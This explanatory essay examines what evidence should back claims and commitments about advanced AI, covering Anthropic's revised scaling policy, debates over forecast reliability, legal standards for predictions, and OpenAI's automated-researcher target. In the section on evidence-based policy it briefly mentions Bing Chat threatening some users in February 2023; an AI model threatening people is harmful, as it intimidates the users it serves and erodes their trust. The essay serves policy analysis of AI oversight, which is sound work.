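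### If-then commitments

AI companies have made promises that are meant to be firmer. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to introduce certain safeguards if its models reach a certain level of ability. Anthropic published the best-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

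People who disagree about timelines can both accept such a promise. Suppose keeping it would cost a company $10 billion. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance that AI will reach the threshold would put the expected cost at only $500 million. A colleague who thinks AI will almost certainly reach it gets a promise of protection when it is needed.

This is also why such promises are fragile. The company agrees to them when the expected cost is $500 million, but if AI reaches the threshold, keeping the promise costs the full $10 billion. By then the company has a much stronger reason to change its policy, and it can usually do so if it wrote the policy itself.

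### Anthropic rewrites its policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, but the stronger protections it had expected to introduce for more capable models became mostly recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds, such as those for biological weapons, had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so they hadn't persuaded others that the risks were serious. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. For example, RAND had judged in a study that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

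Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts most weight on competition. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it had an incentive not to announce a crossing because that crossing could force it to pause or spend heavily.

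These are serious reasons, but the company could have foreseen some of them in 2023, when it already had competitors. Its first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency involving a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the 2026 revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

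Anthropic withdrew a safety commitment that might have stopped it from competing, but it kept another that, by its own account, it could meet at reasonable cost. In May 2025 it introduced the stronger safeguards its policy required against chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but those who conclude that safety promises from AI companies are worthless go too far.

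Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise they doubted Anthropic would keep. They welcome the regular risk reports Anthropic now has to publish, but point out that the company still largely assesses itself. Being honest about a weak commitment is an improvement, but it doesn't replace the protection people thought they had.

Every other developer can also argue from competition. If they all do, none of them will pause, even if each would agree to pause together with the others. Anthropic has tried to allow for this by promising to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Neither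 promise applies if even one close rival is careless, and both require evidence about work that rivals keep secret.

A body outside the companies could judge the evidence and bind all of them at once, which Anthropic's policy describes as probably the best solution. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic should then press governments harder for strong regulation. So far, laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, rather than setting the conditions under which they must stop. Anthropic keeps changing its own conditions and procedures. The changelog of a later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

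## What standard of evidence to ask for

Anthropic set its own conditions for pausing, so it could also change them. But a government that wants to restrict every AI company has to justify the restriction to people who don't believe the forecasts behind it. Researchers disagree about how good a forecast has to be before a government may act on it.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both Princeton researchers, don't mind companies using such estimates. But they think a democratic government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who offers it a probability must be able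 to justify the number. They know of only three ways to do that:

- from past cases, as an insurer does with drivers;
- from a theory, as scientists do with asteroids, where thousands of small impacts and some physics give the frequency of large ones;
- from personal judgement, which others might trust because of the forecaster's record.

They think all three fail for extinction by AI. Nothing in the past resembles it closely enough, and nobody has a reliable theory of it. Judgements also differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

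Track records can't settle the disagreement, because they hardly reveal errors about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of telling from their Brier scores which forecaster is better.

That last argument doesn't carry over to timelines, because few forecasters give AGI a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose a series of unrelated events each have a true probability of 20%, and one forecaster always says 20% while another always says 30%. After about 170 events, the first forecaster has a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. Outcomes in AI share causes, so a real comparison would take more than 170 questions, but far fewer than a trillion.

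The other objections do apply to timelines. Davidson's favourite reference class gave estimates of the chance of AGI within ten years that differed by a factor of more than twenty. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise forecasts such as Cotra's that assume AGI will need about as much computation as a brain, because such assumptions are far shakier than those about asteroids.

But they accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because these events are neither unique nor rare. They object to AGI forecasts mainly because of how AGI is defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with this figure but considered it useless for policy because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

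A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast. A government's decisions imply probabilities even if it refuses to discuss them. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, a government that declines to pay for it is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 1%.

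Narayanan and Kapoor partly address the standard of evidence in a footnote, which says that only people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates. This is a sensible rule for a ban, but a weaker reason to refuse to fund tests of AI systems, because funding tests restricts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

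### Whether AGI carries a special burden

Karnofsky used to share the common view that a claim as wild as transformative AI this century needs exceptionally good arguments. He then tried to quantify that reaction. The claim that a particular start-up will be the next Google has a low starting probability because there are so many start-ups. He looked for a similar reason to think transformative AI very unlikely.

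One way to set a prior is to count centuries. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there will be at least a thousand centuries, and only one can be the most important. Karnofsky gives a 15% to 30% chance that this century is in some sense the most important. He grants that other evidence has to close a gap of about a hundredfold, and he thinks such evidence exists, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

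Economic growth has been steady for two hundred years, but Karnofsky argues that over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated, and that a model fitted to the longer record projects explosive growth starting between 2043 and 2065. He offers this as a reason to keep an open mind and warns against using it as a forecast.

A review of old predictions found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term possibility. On this account, there was one great disappointment rather than the unbroken series implied by the complaint that excited technologists have always promised AGI soon.

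Karnofsky concludes that forecasts of transformative AI carry a burden of proof, but not an enormous one. Davidson, who ignored almost everything about actual AI systems, estimated about a 13% chance of AGI by 2060. To move from 13% to his own 50% for transformative AI, Karnofsky needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2060 as if it isn't. That is substantial, but people find such evidence in ordinary life, and a smoke alarm that goes off in most fires and occasionally for burnt toast provides even stronger evidence of a fire.

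The argument is narrower than people might want, however. Karnofsky was defending forecasts over several decades, and he wrote that the steady growth of recent centuries made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. Most dates executives now give fall in that period. He was also asking what a person should believe, while Narayanan and Kapoor were asking what a government may impose. Someone can reasonably believe there is a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and still think the belief too controversial to justify a ban.

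### When asking for evidence delays it

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that politicians who wait for strong evidence will systematically miss some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and AI companies employ or fund many of them. Unprecedented disasters also leave no evidence beforehand. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.

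Casper and colleagues write that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They quote him alongside a 2024 letter that used similar words to oppose an AI bill in California.

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules produce the missing information. They list 15 goals, including that developers register their largest models, report how much compute they use, and disclose serious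 incidents. In February 2025 the United Kingdom met one of the 15, because it had an institute that tests AI.

The tobacco comparison has the same weakness as the stories about Rutherford. People remember the delays that proved deadly and forget the feared harms that never came, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how often waiting is a mistake. Casper and colleagues also call the downside of requiring companies to register models practically negligible. That is plausible for one form, but all the reporting rules together might be a heavy burden for a small company. They reply that the big developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, which is a good answer for those developers but doesn't address the burden on smaller competitors.

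The evidence could also be biased towards early dates. A company that chooses what to disclose can hide its failures as well as its dangers, and if it hides its failures, its systems will look closer to AGI than they are. Mandatory reports would therefore help sceptics about timelines too. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor about bans is smaller than it looks, since both sides accept that weak evidence can be a reason to hold back.

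Accountants, courts and regulators have been judging claims about unfinished inventions for decades. They don't use a single standard.

### Research on the balance sheet

International Accounting Standard 38 (IAS 38) applies in most large economies outside the United States. Under it, a company must treat spending on research as an expense, which lowers that year's profit. It records spending on development as an asset only from the moment it can demonstrate all of the following:

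- that finishing the product is technically feasible;
- that it intends to finish the product and use or sell it;
- that it is able to use or sell it;
- how the product will probably bring in money or be useful to the company;
- that it has the technical, financial and other resources to finish;
- that it can reliably measure what the development costs.

If a company can't separate research from development, it must treat all the spending as research. The standard gives the example of a firm that spends 1,000 in a year on a new production process but meets the conditions only on 1 December. The firm records the 100 it spent in December as an asset and the other 900 as an expense, which remains an expense even if the process later becomes very profitable.

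The company's managers have to meet this test, and auditors check their work. If the managers fail it, the project can continue, but the accounts show a lower profit and no asset. American rules are generally stricter and treat most research and development spending as an expense, with exceptions for some software.

A company working on AGI would struggle to demonstrate technical feasibility, because nobody has a design that is known to work. It can still record its data centres as assets, because the chips can run other software. So hundreds of billions of dollars of AI assets on a balance sheet are not evidence that an auditor thinks AGI is feasible.

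### Predictions to investors

American law is much more tolerant of predictions that listed companies make to investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives these companies a "safe harbour" from investors' lawsuits over "forward-looking statements" if they identify the statements as predictions and add meaningful cautions about important factors that could make results differ from the prediction. Even without the cautions, investors lose unless they prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

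A general warning that the future is uncertain isn't enough to qualify for the safe harbour. In 2015 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to Harman International, an electronics maker, at an early stage of a lawsuit. Investors alleged that the company had warned them about risks in general terms without telling them that its unsold navigation devices were already becoming obsolete. If a company can't use the safe harbour, investors must still prove fraud to win.

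The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings or cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It also doesn't cover false statements about the present, and authorities have brought cases over several such statements about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas were doing it by hand.

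A listed company faces little legal risk for saying "We expect AGI by 2030" if it believes that prediction, but a claim about the present, such as "Our system now does the work of a researcher", has to be true when the company makes it.

### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, is stricter. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, it has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. An advertiser who says tests prove something must already have the tests. For other claims, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering, among other things, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, and the cost of gathering the evidence.

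An advertiser without evidence breaks the rule even if the product later turns out to work. The FTC can order the company to stop and can seek penalties if it disobeys. Sometimes the FTC also obtains money for customers.

The FTC has applied the rule to AI. DoNotPay sold a subscription to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said the tool was 53% accurate in a test on general text, little better than chance.

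The rule covers only claims that someone could test, so vague claims often don't need evidence. A company needs evidence to advertise that an AI system cures a specific disease, but probably not to say that AI will transform medicine.

### Patents and hunting licences

Patent applicants have to show that their invention already has a use. In the leading American case, *Brenner v. Manson*, the chemist Andrew Manson wanted a patent on a new way to make a known steroid. He couldn't say what the steroid was good for, but pointed out that a closely related compound had slowed tumours in mice. The Supreme Court turned him down in 1966. The majority wrote that a patent "is not a hunting license" and that the inventor must show a specific benefit that is available now.

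An applicant who fails gets no patent but can keep working and apply again after finding a use, though somebody else may apply first. Justice Harlan, who disagreed with the majority, worried that chemists denied a patent would keep their methods secret and slow down everyone's research.

Later courts have applied the rule without requiring a finished product. Someone who wants to patent a drug can rely on laboratory or animal tests and doesn't need trials in people. But hoping that a compound will prove useful for something is still not enough.

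### Who bears the loss

The same company could face all four rules at once. Suppose it is building an AI system that it believes will design a cure for Alzheimer's disease. If the company is publicly traded, it may tell investors what it believes the system will do, with proper cautions. It cannot advertise a cure, record its early research as an asset, or patent a molecule it can't name a use for.

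| Rule | What the claimant gains | Who loses if the claim is wrong | What the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Protection from investors' lawsuits | Investors, who chose to take a risk | Meaningful cautions, or no knowledge that the claim is false |
| IAS 38 | A higher reported profit | Investors and lenders who trust the accounts | Demonstrated feasibility and the other five conditions |
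| Advertising | Sales | Customers, who often can't test the claim | Evidence already in hand |
| Patent | The right to exclude others, usually for up to 20 years | Other researchers and the public | A specific use that exists now |

A surprising claim sometimes needs more evidence. American patent examiners ask for more when an invention seems to contradict established science, as a perpetual-motion machine does. But the four rules differ mainly according to what the claimant wants to do with the claim and who will bear the loss if it is wrong. A patent applicant has to show more than someone who gives investors an honest caution, because investors who have read the caution can decide whether to take the risk, while researchers shut out by the patent had no such choice.

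This pattern supports part of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. A government that bans a kind of AI because of a forecast harms other people if the forecast is wrong, so it should need more than an honest belief. But the same reasoning applies to developers, so the burden of proof can't rest only on the people who want restrictions. A company that releases a dangerous system exposes people who never agreed to the risk, and it should have evidence of safety beforehand, as a drug company must. Requiring a company to file a report imposes far less on others than a ban or a dangerous release, so a plausible concern may be enough to justify it.

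### RAND's ranking of signals

Once people know how much evidence they need, they must still decide which evidence to trust. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six kinds of signal about AI timelines.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AI needs it, but also needs other things |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational |
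| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters aren't representative |
| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in the inputs matter a great deal |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts don't agree on how fast AI will spread |

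According to a note under their table, the ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. A reader could easily miss this and conclude that growth in computing power is a highly reliable guide to when AGI will arrive. Moravec's forecast of computer speeds was also reliable, but that didn't make it a reliable guide to AGI's arrival.

It can make sense to give the movement of forecasts a high rating and the forecasts themselves a low one, but only if the error in the forecasts stays the same. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy still shows correctly that somebody has gained two. The survey of AI researchers changed whom it recruited in the year its median date moved most, so its error may have changed too.

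### Five questions

Most claims about AGI will never come before a court or an auditor. A reader can still put some of the same questions to them:

1. By what steps would this happen, and which of them has nobody managed yet?
2. What should we see first, and by what date?
3. What result would make the person who made the claim withdraw it?
4. Who else can measure the result?
5. If the claim is wrong, what will that cost, and who will pay?

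The last answer determines how demanding to be about the other four. Repeating a weak forecast in conversation does no harm, but a government needs good answers to all five questions before it cancels a research programme because of a forecast.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, announced in a livestream in October 2025, is more specific than most claims of its kind. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the 2028 goal as AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously.

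On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements" and was making strong progress towards the researcher goal. It now described the researcher as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. One system could fit both this description and Harvey's, since people also supervise scientists who run whole projects. But a system that needed frequent correction might fit only the newer one.

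OpenAI has explained only part of the mechanism. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that the company is combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Pachocki's aim is "a whole research lab in a data center". Agents already do some of the work well. They succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to a follow-up by the company, also called *Research acceleration* (2026).

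Nobody has yet automated research judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists it among the agents' weaknesses, along with planning experiments. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models. However, some of those who work on the first stage of training said they had developed solutions together with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. OpenAI's account explains how agents could make research faster, but not how they will learn to choose what is worth researching.

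OpenAI deserves credit for setting an intermediate goal with a date, which few forecasters do, but the goal was easy to meet. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

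The success rates in the follow-up are more informative. Between March and October 2026, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success keep multiplying at the same pace for another 17 months, both rates will be about 92% in March 2028. An agent with a 92% chance of success on each task would complete a project of twenty such tasks in a row, all of which must go right, about one time in five without help. This is a rough calculation from two measurements. Agents could do better if they learn to catch their own mistakes, or worse if the later steps of a project are harder to define.

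OpenAI's September post doesn't give a result that would lead the company to drop the date. It promises that OpenAI will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe, which is a good policy but also gives the company an easy explanation for a missed target. OpenAI could prevent that by recording how long each pause lasts and what it delays. The company's figures suggest that some restrictions delay less than people might assume. After OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra models in August, the computing used for them in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of that capacity to other models.

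A fair test would have outsiders choose, say, twenty research questions that nobody has published on. OpenAI's system and human researchers would get the same time to work on them, and reviewers would judge the results without knowing who produced them. If the system did clearly worse in early 2028, the claim would have failed.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet make such a comparison. The company chose the tasks, used an AI classifier to judge success, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. According to iXBT, it also warned that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. OpenAI asked 101 employees what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team that would rather have six people with agents than ten without must think that agents raise each person's output by at least two thirds.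 But the programmers in METR's trial also believed, wrongly, that AI had made them faster.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, provides a partial outside check. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. Over 2026, the agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold, so a large increase in the use of agents has come with at most a modest increase in the speed of progress. This isn't strong evidence against the target, because research started in the autumn may not show up in models until 2027 and the two figures cover different periods. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report such indicators, which is the kind of process rule Casper and colleagues favour.

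The harm from a wrong date depends on who relies on it. If the automated researcher arrives two years late, investors who paid for early data centres may lose money, but they can demand warnings and spread their risks. A government that thinks the date might be right can require regular reports now and will lose little if the date is wrong. Cutting funding for human alignment research because automated researchers would soon take over would be far more dangerous. OpenAI hopes that automated research will help solve alignment, but it also writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".
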